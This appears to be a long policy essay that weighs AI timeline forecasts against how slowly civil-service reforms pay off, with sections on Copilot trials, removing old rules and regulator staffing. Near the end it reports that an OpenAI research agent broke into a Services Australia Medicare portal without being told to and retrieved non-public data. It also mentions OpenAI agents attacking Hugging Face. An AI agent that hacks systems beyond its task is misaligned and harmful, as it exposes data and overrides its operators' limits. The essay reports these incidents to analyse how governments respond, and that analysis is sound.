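Large surveys of experts have produced even later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the surveyors asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that their wording probably explains most of the gap.

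The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

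None of these milestones is the same as transformative AI. A company could replace its researchers in 2027 while a benefits office carried on as usual for years. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A government planning for AI's economic effects therefore has longer than the earliest dates suggest, although a dangerous cyberattack could come before AI has spread through the economy.

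### How much to trust each view

The November update has drawn objections. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He reports that inside OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

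The longer forecasts have a different weakness: the people who make them have repeatedly underestimated recent progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

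This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, and they no longer come only from specialists. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports for the defence press that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. But someone who is right about next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about how many obstacles remain before AI transforms the economy. A reasonable starting point is to weight the short, medium and long views equally, and a reader who trusts one group more can change the weights.

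### The calculation

Let *T* be the time until transformative AI arrives and *L* the payoff lag, both measured from the decision to reform. The reform matures in time if *T* is longer than *L*. The simplest way to estimate the probability is to assume that AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median wait is *m* years, then:

P(*T* > *L*) = 2^(−*L*/*m*)

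If the median is six years and the chance of arrival is constant from year to year, the probability that AI still hasn't arrived halves every six years. It is 50% after six years, 31% after ten (2^(−10/6) ≈ 0.31), and 25% after twelve.

The table starts from the end of 2026 and uses three median times to transformative AI. The short view has a median of 1.5 years, which allows some months for the wider effects to begin after a superhuman researcher appears in 2027. The medium view has a median of six years, which adds two years to the Metaculus date for the same reason. The long view has a median of 23 years, close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050.

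| Payoff lag | Short view (*m* = 1.5) | Medium view (*m* = 6) | Long view (*m* = 23) | Equal weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 71% | 91% | 62% |
| 5 years | 10% | 56% | 86% | 51% |
| 10 years | 1% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| 20 years | About 0% | 10% | 55% | 22% |

The allowances for AI's effects to spread are guesses, but they make little difference to the results for slow reforms. Without them, the short and medium medians would be about one and four years. The long median should arguably be later, because the experts' median of 2050 assumes that AI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s, about 30 years away. With medians of one, four and 30 years, the averages are 55% for a three-year reform, 32% for a ten-year reform and 22% for a twenty-year reform.

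The weights on the three views matter far more than whether the short view's median is 2027 or 2029, which hardly changes the result. With 60% on the short view, 30% on the medium and 10% on the long, the chance that a ten-year reform pays off in time falls to 17%. With 20% on the short view, 30% on the medium and 50% on the long, it rises to 47%. The long view accounts for about two-thirds of the ten-year reform's chance in the table and 85% of the twenty-year reform's. So the case that slow reform can pay off before transformative AI arrives depends mostly on whether that arrival could still be decades away.

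Ord's figures are somewhat more favorable to slow projects. *Broad Timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the interview with Wiblin, he says a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50%. The equal-weight average implies a loss of 49%, near the top of that range.

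### Why a single date misleads

The three views combined give a median arrival date of about early 2032. A ten-year reform still has a 35% chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives, and a four-year reform has a 44% chance of being late. A minister who planned for AI to arrive exactly on the median date would overlook both possibilities, cancelling every ten-year reform as useless and treating every four-year reform as safe.

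Even a forecaster with a short timeline can see a substantial chance that slow reform will pay off before transformative AI arrives. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's forecast earlier in 2026 had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work, but included a 24% chance that such AI would arrive after January 2037. A ten-year reform begun at the end of 2026 would mature just before then. Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates, so he would presumably now put that chance below 24%.

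We should also work out the probability under each view before averaging. For a three-year reform, this gives a 62% chance of maturing in time. Averaging the medians of 1.5, 6 and 23 years first, then applying the formula to the resulting ten-year median, gives 82%. That is too high because a ten-year median understates the chance of very early arrival, which is large under the short view.

The average also changes as time passes. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the short view will look much less likely, with the weights shifting to about 9% on the short view, 38% on the medium and 53% on the long. A ten-year reform started then would have a 51% chance of maturing before AI arrives. Starting immediately still gives better odds. Seen from the end of 2026, a reform has a 35% chance of maturing in time if it starts immediately, compared with 29% if it starts at the end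 of 2030. The 51% is higher because it assumes that AI has not arrived by the end of 2030.

### Partial benefits and early losses

The table treats a reform as worthless until its full effect arrives, which is too harsh for many reforms. The American post offices, for example, improved gradually over several years. We can treat each part of the benefit as a small reform with its own lag. If a ten-year reform delivers a third of its benefit after three years and the rest after ten, the expected share in place when AI arrives is:

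(1/3 × 62%) + (2/3 × 35%) ≈ 44%

If the benefit instead builds up steadily from the first day, the expected share is the average of P(*T* > *t*) for *t* from zero to *L*. This gives 78%, 56% and 42% for three-year, ten-year and twenty-year reforms. The twenty-year reform gains most in relative terms, almost doubling from 22%. A government pursuing a slow reform despite short timelines can therefore raise the expected share considerably by starting with the parts that help soonest.

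Losses during the transition have the opposite effect. The reorganisation in the earlier example brings a 10% loss for two years and a 5% gain afterwards, so it helps on average only if the chance of a crisis in those two years is below one in three. If the crisis comes when transformative AI arrives, weighting the views equally puts that chance at 29%, and the reorganisation helps slightly on average. The chance is 60% on the short view, which makes the reorganisation clearly harmful on average, and 6% on the long view, which makes it clearly beneficial.

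### Where a constant chance goes wrong

We can test the formula against the Metaculus forecast, because the site publishes more than the median. In late October the median was about four years away. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, the probability of arrival would reach 25% around mid-2028 and 75% in late 2034. The forecasters put the 25% point about three months earlier and the 75% point about two years later. So the formula fits the near future quite well but makes very late arrival look too unlikely. It gives a ten-year reform an 18% chance of maturing in time, whereas the Metaculus forecast gives about 25%.

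This happens because the yearly chance often falls over time. In August, according to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That implies a yearly chance of about 24% until 2030 and 13% afterwards. Halstead has since moved to earlier dates, but a falling chance still makes sense. If the current methods work, they may work soon, and if they haven't worked by the early 2030s, progress probably depends on new ideas that nobody can schedule. Averaging the three views captures some of this decline, with the combined yearly chance falling from 17% in the first year to about 6% in the eleventh.

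The error also makes slow reform look worse than it should under the long view. A constant yearly chance of arrival with a 23-year median implies a 26% probability of arrival within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, assuming AI arrives before 2100, which works out to about 20% overall. By their forecast, a ten-year reform has a more than 80% chance of maturing in time, compared with 74% in the table. Using their forecast would raise the equal-weight average by two or three points.

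For the short view, the table could be wrong in the other direction, and a three-year reform might have less than the 25% chance shown. Supporters of this view expect a burst of progress in 2027, so if they are right, transformation is likely to come within a year or two of that. The table assumes a constant chance of arrival, which spreads the date more widely and leaves a quarter of the probability after the end of 2029.

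The formula also leaves out anything people might do to slow AI down. Since August the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and Zvi points out that joint action by AI companies or governments would make timelines longer. A short pause would mainly help governments that have quick reforms ready to carry out. If an agreement guaranteed two years without transformative AI and then left the yearly chances of its arrival as they are now, a three-year reform's chance of maturing in time would rise from 62% to 83%, but a ten-year reform's would rise only from 35% to 40%.

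### The chance that the reform works at all

A reform that matures before AI arrives can still fail. The probability of a useful result in time is roughly:

P(success in time) = P(*T* > *L*) × P(the reform works)

The World Bank's record suggested that somewhat less than half of reforms to a whole civil service succeed. If we assume a 45% success rate, a ten-year reform has about a 16% chance of succeeding and maturing before transformative AI arrives, and a twenty-year reform has about a 10% chance. The success rate already accounts for reforms that governments abandoned, so we don't need to lower it again for abandonment. It comes from poorer countries, and we have no comparable figure for rich ones.

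Nobody has a good estimate of the overall success rate for quick reforms either. If half of them work, a three-year reform has about a 31% chance of succeeding before transformative AI arrives. A ten-year reform would then have to do about twice as much good when it works to have the same expected benefit. That is quite possible, since better recruitment could improve every part of a department, while a target for processing times improves one office.

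The multiplication assumes that success and timing are independent, but they may not be. Rapid advances in AI could distract ministers from a reform or draw away the specialists it needs, which would make the true figure lower. They could also frighten a government into supporting a reform it would otherwise have dropped, which would make the figure higher.

Two years of political argument before the decision would cut a three-year reform's chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives from 62% to 51%, but a ten-year reform's only from 35% to 32%. Delay lowers the chance most for the fastest reforms because so much of the risk that AI arrives first falls in the next few years.

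## Can AI itself shorten the delay?

AI will probably speed up only some parts of civil-service reform. AI tools can save officials time within months, and they can find outdated rules much faster than lawyers can by hand. But nobody has yet shown that the time saved improves what government delivers, and politicians still have to decide which rules to repeal.

Supporters of AI tools argue that the tools raise the output of existing staff, so a government needn't wait for new recruits. Many reformers reply that old rules on procurement, data and hiring block the use of these tools, so reform has to come first. A more radical view is that AI will soon do much of the work, which would make a decade spent improving recruitment largely pointless.

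### How much time the tools save

In the largest British trial, in late 2024, twelve public bodies gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, but the trial had no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions made a better comparison in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 of its Copilot users and 2,535 staff without Copilot, adjusted for differences in their jobs and attitudes to AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Even this figure relies on self-reports. Many users had volunteered, and nobody had measured how long their tasks took before the trial. The department gave Copilot only to head-office staff, so we can't tell how much it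 would help in a job centre.

In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade checked some of these reports with a stopwatch. First, 300 users kept a diary of what they used Copilot for and estimated how long each task would have taken without it. If a user threw away the result, or did the task only because she had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average estimated saving on data analysis from two hours to 36 minutes per task.

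The evaluators then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Average saving in the diaries | Difference in the observed test | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 29 minutes faster | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds faster | 4.3 and 4 |
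| Making slides | None | 8 minutes faster | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes slower | 1.5 and 2.7 |

The test tasks were short, so the two sets of times aren't directly comparable. With only eleven people, differences in skill could also explain any of these results. Still, there is good reason to be wary of self-reported savings, because users believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, while the people in the test were slower with it and made more mistakes.

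The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings from Copilot had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others attended training or went for a walk at lunchtime.

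If the 19 minutes did become useful work, the gain would be about 4% of a working day. A government that replaced 6% of its staff each year with people who were 20% more productive would need almost four years to gain as much. By year ten its gain would be about 9%, so better recruitment would eventually do more, but the tools could help much sooner. These trials had ended by March 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the savings available today are probably larger. Even with better tools, though, departments may not turn the saved time into faster or more accurate decisions.

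### Clearing out old rules

AI can also speed up reform itself. Stanford researchers built a tool that searched 500 million words of state law for reporting requirements, fees and commissions, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). They found that the number of reports California law requires had grown by 400% since 2000, and that agencies may never have completed 30% of the continuing ones. Producing one state report took 3,500 staff hours, about a year of full-time work for two people.

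The researchers tested the tool with San Francisco's city attorney in 2025, and the city has since passed legislation streamlining more than a third of its reporting requirements. In July 2026 New York's governor drew on the same work in ordering state agencies to remove outdated rules. This is fast for civil-service reform, though the account comes from Stanford and describes its own project. The changes are to rules, and they will pay off only if officials use the time they save on reports for more valuable work.

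Unread reports are also easy to cut, because few people lose anything when they disappear. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, describes a harder case in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*. New Jersey's unemployment insurance has 7,119 pages of active regulations, although the programme must be able to handle ten or twenty times its normal number of claims in a crisis. AI could draft a much shorter version, but Pahlka points out that it can't get that version passed and that almost every bad rule benefits somebody. She no longer thinks that showing a rule is foolish is enough to get rid of it.

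AI may therefore shorten the delay only modestly. Suppose a ten-year reform spends its first two years reviewing old rules and drafting new ones, and AI cuts this to six months. The reform would then pay off after eight and a half years. With equal weight on the short, medium and long timelines, its chance of paying off before transformative AI arrives would rise from 35% to 39%.

### Rules that keep the tools out

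Pahlka (2024) argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* that sensible laws become stricter as they pass down through a cautious bureaucracy. Under the federal law on information security, a software team is supposed to pick the safeguards it needs from a list of about 300. But several layers of managers have to approve the software, and most lack the technical knowledge to judge the team's choices, so the safest option for them is to require all 300. This can delay the software by months or years and leaves the team less time for the testing that would make it secure.

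President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked agencies to consult the public about their use of it. Pahlka feared that this would take too long. She notes that federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time the technology would be long out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody found out whether she was right. Her argument still applies to any new safeguard, including ones that most people would support.

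A tool that needs four years of consultation and one year to install has a 51% chance of being in use before transformative AI arrives, again with equal weight on the three timelines. If consultation took one year, the chance would be 71%.

Hiring rules cause trouble too. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest held by a Pentagon technology team to find security flaws in its software. The team encouraged him to apply for a job, but a personnel officer who didn't understand his résumé rejected him. He was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and try again. Senior officials had to intervene repeatedly before the Pentagon hired him.

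Auditors have found that the shortage of expertise extends beyond this case. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some federal officials said they had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and understanding the costs of AI. Their agencies also didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases. An agency with these problems could buy an unsuitable AI system even if it bought quickly.

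Yet the rules haven't stopped AI from spreading. GAO counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, increased ninefold. The British departments issued thousands of Copilot licences without reforming the civil service first. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The order doesn't show that anyone has met the deadline.

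The American inventories are a poor guide to how much work AI does, because one entry could be a chatbot that a dozen people have tried and another a system that helps analyse thousands of veterans' claims. Most likely, unreformed rules allow assistants for individual staff but delay more ambitious uses, such as connecting several agencies' records or redesigning how an office decides claims. No study cited here has tested this by comparing reformed and unreformed agencies.

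Good management can also achieve a lot under existing rules. Pahlka contrasts two federal projects from 2024, neither of which used AI as far as she knew. The tax service built a free filing tool with an in-house team, and 90% of users who answered a survey rated it above average or excellent. The Education Department relied on rigid contracts for its new student-aid form, though it was free to do otherwise, and for a while lost track of 70,000 emails containing documents from students' parents. Pahlka told the Senate in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024) that how tightly the government constrains AI would not be the main influence on whether services improve.

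So reform of the whole civil service doesn't have to come first. A government could free one capable team from the few rules that slow it down most, and reform the rest later. The team would still need people who know what to do with the freedom. Under Biden, agencies received permission to hire AI specialists faster, but Pahlka found the results disappointing, partly because many agencies didn't know what they would use AI for.

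### The case for faster adoption

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) treats the government's slow use of AI as a danger in itself. Technical staff are scarce, procurement is complicated, and computer systems are old. Data is often sensitive, scattered or still on paper. Officials have little to gain from trying something new and may be blamed if it fails. Most of these problems are older than AI, so Forethought expects them to persist while companies that use AI well gain the money and experience to use it better.

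The gap can grow even if the government's delay stays the same. Suppose the amount of work AI can do doubles each year, from 10 units to 20, 40 and 80. An agency that is always one year behind trails the leaders by 10 units in the second year, 20 in the third and 40 in the fourth.

Forethought mainly recommends measures that would make adoption faster and safer, such as better pay for technical staff, simpler purchasing of AI systems that experts have already checked, and cleaner data. Agencies should also be able to test AI before using it for important decisions. Safeguards need to be simple, because overstretched agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they are most needed.

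Forethought also asks what should happen if adoption stays slow. In a scenario it calls "state capacity collapse", the federal government becomes too weak to respond to the dangers of AI. Its proposed backstops include independent auditors, AI institutions in other countries and safety agreements made directly with AI companies. In another scenario, a crisis frightens the government into installing powerful AI with little testing. Teams of outside experts who had agreed in advance to help could make this less dangerous. Forethought considers both scenarios worryingly probable but doesn't say how probable.

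These plans would take much less time than reforming the whole civil service, which makes them attractive if transformative AI is close. They could also make reform seem less urgent, even though only a government can compel a company to withdraw a model that fails an outside auditor's tests.

Critics of Forethought's argument doubt that incompetence is the main problem, and think regulation depends more on willing politicians than on capable officials. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that some of these critics consider well drafted, but the governor vetoed it. Defenders answer that regulation also needs capable officials, since a law requiring safety tests does little if nobody in government can tell whether a company has complied. That seems right, but better officials could still achieve very little while politicians remain unwilling.

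Critics also worry that officials who depend on AI tools will hesitate to restrict the companies that supply them, and that government contracts will help fund faster AI development. The funding worry looks smaller, because most of the industry's money comes from private customers and investors. In-house experts and several competing suppliers would reduce dependence, but a department that can't do its daily work without AI will still have a strong reason to keep AI running.

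The claim that gradual adoption is safer than a sudden rush is plausible, but Forethought argues for it without data. Perhaps the most important objection is that if the plan is to make the whole government more competent, so that the public will trust it to regulate AI, the benefits could easily arrive too late. Forethought's advice to concentrate on a few key agencies, including the ones that test AI and protect computer networks, largely avoids that problem.

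### Does AI make better recruitment obsolete?

If AI can do a clerk's job, a government may not hire anyone through a new entrance exam for clerks. Suppose 8% of clerical staff leave each year and the government replaces none of them because AI has taken over their work. The clerical workforce would shrink by 44% in seven years without any dismissals, and the exam would have had no effect on it.

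There is little evidence yet that AI is shortening the delay. The British evaluations measured time, satisfaction and quality, and they don't show whether departments could manage with fewer people. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff rated Copilot less suitable for their work than personnel and communications staff did, because legal and policy work depended on context and exact wording. Those were 2024 tools, so it would be risky to plan the next decade on the assumption that AI can't do such work.

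Until AI can work without supervision, automation may make the quality of the remaining staff more important. Imagine an official who used to decide ten claims a day and now checks fifty AI drafts a day, two of which are wrong. If she catches 90% of the mistakes, one bad decision gets through in a five-day week. If she catches half, five do. The government needs fewer officials, but choosing or training them badly does more harm.

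A manager who checks an AI system's work has to know what a good decision looks like, and many people learn that by doing the routine work themselves. A government that stops recruiting juniors now could have few managers in fifteen years who can spot an AI system's errors. This argument rests on an analogy with how people learn most jobs, and it loses its force if AI becomes better than people at checking AI.

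Laws may also slow the change. According to Pahlka, New York has banned changing a public servant's job because of AI. Such a law protects staff from being replaced by tools that don't work, but it could keep the state hiring for jobs that no longer need doing.

### Which parts of reform gain value

We can sort the parts of a reform by whether AI makes them more or less valuable. Much of this sorting relies on argument, because nobody has measured how a reform's value changes as officials use more AI.

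| Part of reform | Likely effect of AI on its value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to change rules and act on AI's findings | Higher | Some evidence: in San Francisco, AI found the old requirements but legislation had to change them |
| Usable data | Higher | Some evidence: officials and researchers report that poor data obstructs AI, but nobody has measured the gain from fixing it |
| Staff who can buy AI and check its work | Higher | Some evidence: GAO found shortages of experts, and Copilot users made serious errors in a very small test |
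| Clear responsibility for decisions, and a way to appeal | Higher | Argument: one faulty system could make the same mistake in thousands of cases |
| Careful selection for posts that need judgement | Higher for each post, though there may be fewer posts | Argument |
| Recruiting large numbers of clerks | Lower | Argument: no trial here measured a fall in the staff a department needs |
| Training in routine summaries and notes | Lower | Weak evidence: AI did well at summarising in the same small test |

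A general entrance exam for thousands of junior clerks, the kind of slow reform most governments inherited, looks like a poor investment if its main benefits would come after 2035. Work on data, legal powers and technical management looks better, because it would help today's staff use today's tools and would still be useful if AI later did much more of the work.

The sorting may not apply to countries where politicians hand out clerical jobs as rewards. Even if AI could do a clerk's work, a minister might still want to give a supporter the job, so a merit system could still save money and protect competent staff there. Those governments may also keep more records on paper, which would make usable data more valuable but slower to produce.

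## Does a slow reform still matter if transformative AI arrives first?

A reform that is unfinished when transformative AI arrives can still be useful if governments keep making important decisions for several years afterwards. It will help very little if a few decisions in the first months settle most of what follows. A ten-year reform has a 35% chance of paying off in time if the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, and a 51% chance if the deadline is five years later.

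### Moving the deadline

Let *D* be the number of years after transformative AI arrives in which government decisions still make a large difference. A reform matures in time if *T* + *D* is longer than *L*, so the probability becomes P(*T* > *L* − *D*). The table gives equal weight to the same short, medium and long timelines as before.

| Payoff lag | No time after arrival | Six months | Five years | Thirty years |
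|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 62% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 35% | 37% | 51% | 100% |
| 20 years | 22% | 22% | 27% | 100% |

These figures assume that AI's arrival doesn't interrupt the reform and that *D* is the same on every timeline, although people who expect AI soon often expect a fast takeoff too. If the short timeline leaves no time after arrival and the other two leave five years, the three-year reform's chance of maturing in time falls from 100% to 75%. The ten-year reform's chance falls only from 51% to 48%, because it would rarely mature in time on the short timeline anyway.

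### If takeoff lasts months

The best argument for a fast takeoff starts from AI that can do AI research. A company could run thousands of copies of such a system day and night, and they could improve its software without waiting for new factories. Each improvement could also make the next one quicker. If the first round took four months and each later round took two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into a year. Limits such as chip supply and the time experiments take would eventually slow progress, but AI might already be far beyond human ability by then.

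A government might then have only a few decisions to make, such as whether to let the company continue and who should control the result. It would have to make them with the staff and legal powers it already had. Suppose 40 officials advise on those decisions, 6% of staff leave each year, and a hiring reform began five years ago. On average, only about 11 of the 40 would have been hired under the reform, and most of those would be junior. A government that expected this kind of takeoff would do better to fill the 40 posts well now.

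Some parts of a broad reform could still help. Protection from political dismissal, for example, affects existing staff almost at once. A half-finished merger would be more likely to do harm. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their officials might have little part in decisions about transformative AI, and reform there would matter mainly for coping with its effects.

### If the transition lasts years

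Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects a slower process. He thinks years will probably pass between AI that can do most human work and AI far beyond human ability, because businesses need time to adopt AI, researchers may need new methods, and data centres take time to build. Governments would keep real power in the meantime, because the most advanced AI needs so much hardware and electricity that it is hard to hide from a capable state. Leicht also expects job losses and international tension to make politicians willing to consider drastic measures, including some disastrous ones.

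A half-complete reform is worth much more in this case, because it can keep maturing while the decisions are being made. Five years after AI arrives, for example, the hiring reform would have raised the share of new staff from 27% to 46%.

But the demands on government could grow much faster than its performance. Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 claims a week when job losses push new claims to 3,000. A reform that makes its staff 20% more productive lets it decide 1,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 a week instead of 2,000. If simpler rules cut the time each claim takes by two-thirds, the office could keep up. A government preparing for a difficult transition should therefore prioritize laws and systems that can cope with a surge, such as simpler rules for unemployment insurance.

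The transition could also end the reform. Leicht fears that mass unemployment or conflict between countries could make sound policy almost impossible, however capable the officials are. If upheaval raised the chance that a reform is dropped in any given year from 10% to 20%, its chance of surviving another five years would fall from 59% to 33%.

Leicht still thinks governments should build capacity beforehand, since a shock big enough to persuade politicians may come too late for them to act on it. His suggestions include substantial reform, keeping policymakers well informed, and getting people who understand AI into government jobs. The last two could help within a year or two. He acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover a takeoff that takes only months.

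### If AI spreads over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society the way electricity and the internet did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they present this as their median expectation, without giving probabilities. In a set of slides with the same title, based on that work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

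Their view is strongest on the difference between inventing a technology and using it well. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them. AI could face similar delays even if the models improve quickly. British departments gave thousands of staff an AI assistant but couldn't show that productivity had risen.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no deadline, so even a twenty-year reform has time to mature and the government can correct mistakes along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on reducing uncertainty about AI and on resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm). They warn that drastic measures meant to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Resilience depends largely on competent inspectors and reliable computer systems, so the case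 for slow reform is strongest if they are right.

However, accidents can happen early even when adoption is slow. A model can break into a computer system before its developer has sold it to anyone, as happened several times in 2026. A government would therefore need some reforms to produce results much sooner than others.

### An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs how officials responded, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

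OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips at 2.42am. Services Australia's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after nine days. When a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

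That was a sensible way to handle an ordinary hack. But an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to, and the officials whose job is to understand such behaviour didn't know about it. This is a good example of a half-complete reform, because the AI Safety Institute had opened earlier that year but other agencies had no habit of calling it.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. About 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and less than six between the email and the portal going offline, so faster officials could have shortened the total only slightly. A larger improvement would have required a legal duty on OpenAI to report the breach, or the ability to detect it without OpenAI's help. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never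 have come to light without the email.

Five days could be much too slow next time. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports the home affairs minister Tony Burke's claim that the usual time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If a hostile hacker had discovered the flaw when OpenAI's email arrived, an attack at that speed would probably have come by lunchtime, a day before anyone at the agency read the email.

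Services Australia could fix part of this within weeks by checking the inbox around the clock and adding the AI Safety Institute to its emergency contacts. Replacing old computer systems takes longer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a legacy system. The government later told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

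The agency may also have had older problems with its routines. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. Performance improved later in 2025, and processing privacy breaches is different work from investigating a hack, but six years of missed deadlines still suggest a weakness that a new contact list wouldn't fix.

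In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced a new AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The review recommends that officials consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents, but it sets no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government made its decision within about two months of OpenAI's email, but the wait for the reform to pay off has only just begun.

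### Europe questions the AI developers

The European Union had much longer to prepare. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

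Officials now have to judge whether the answers are true. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing use itself. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

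The unit responsible for this work had 36 staff when its powers began in August (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It will probably need more than 150, and the EU's fixed pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff (Dagens PS, *EU blir världens AI-polis*). To reach 150 in three years, the unit would have to add 38 people a year, more than its entire staff in August, and also replace everyone who left. It also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). Civil-service reforms typically aim for more flexible pay and faster senior appointments, which would have helped here if the EU had achieved them before 2024.

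A small unit can still do good work. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with regulators, thinks the AI Office prepared its questions well (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But more staff wouldn't solve every problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (*New York Times*, cited in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Only legislators can close such a gap, though experienced officials might have noticed it earlier.

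When a regulator hires staff could matter as much as how many it hires. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, said that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, specialists who join in 2028 will inherit expectations set by the first 36 officials, and a regulator that is half ready at the start may achieve more than one that is fully ready two years later.

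### Did preparation help against COVID-19?

The COVID-19 pandemic strained every government at once, so it is a rough test of whether capacity built beforehand helps in a sudden shock. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful association between a country's pandemic-preparedness score and either its infection rate or the share of infected people who died.

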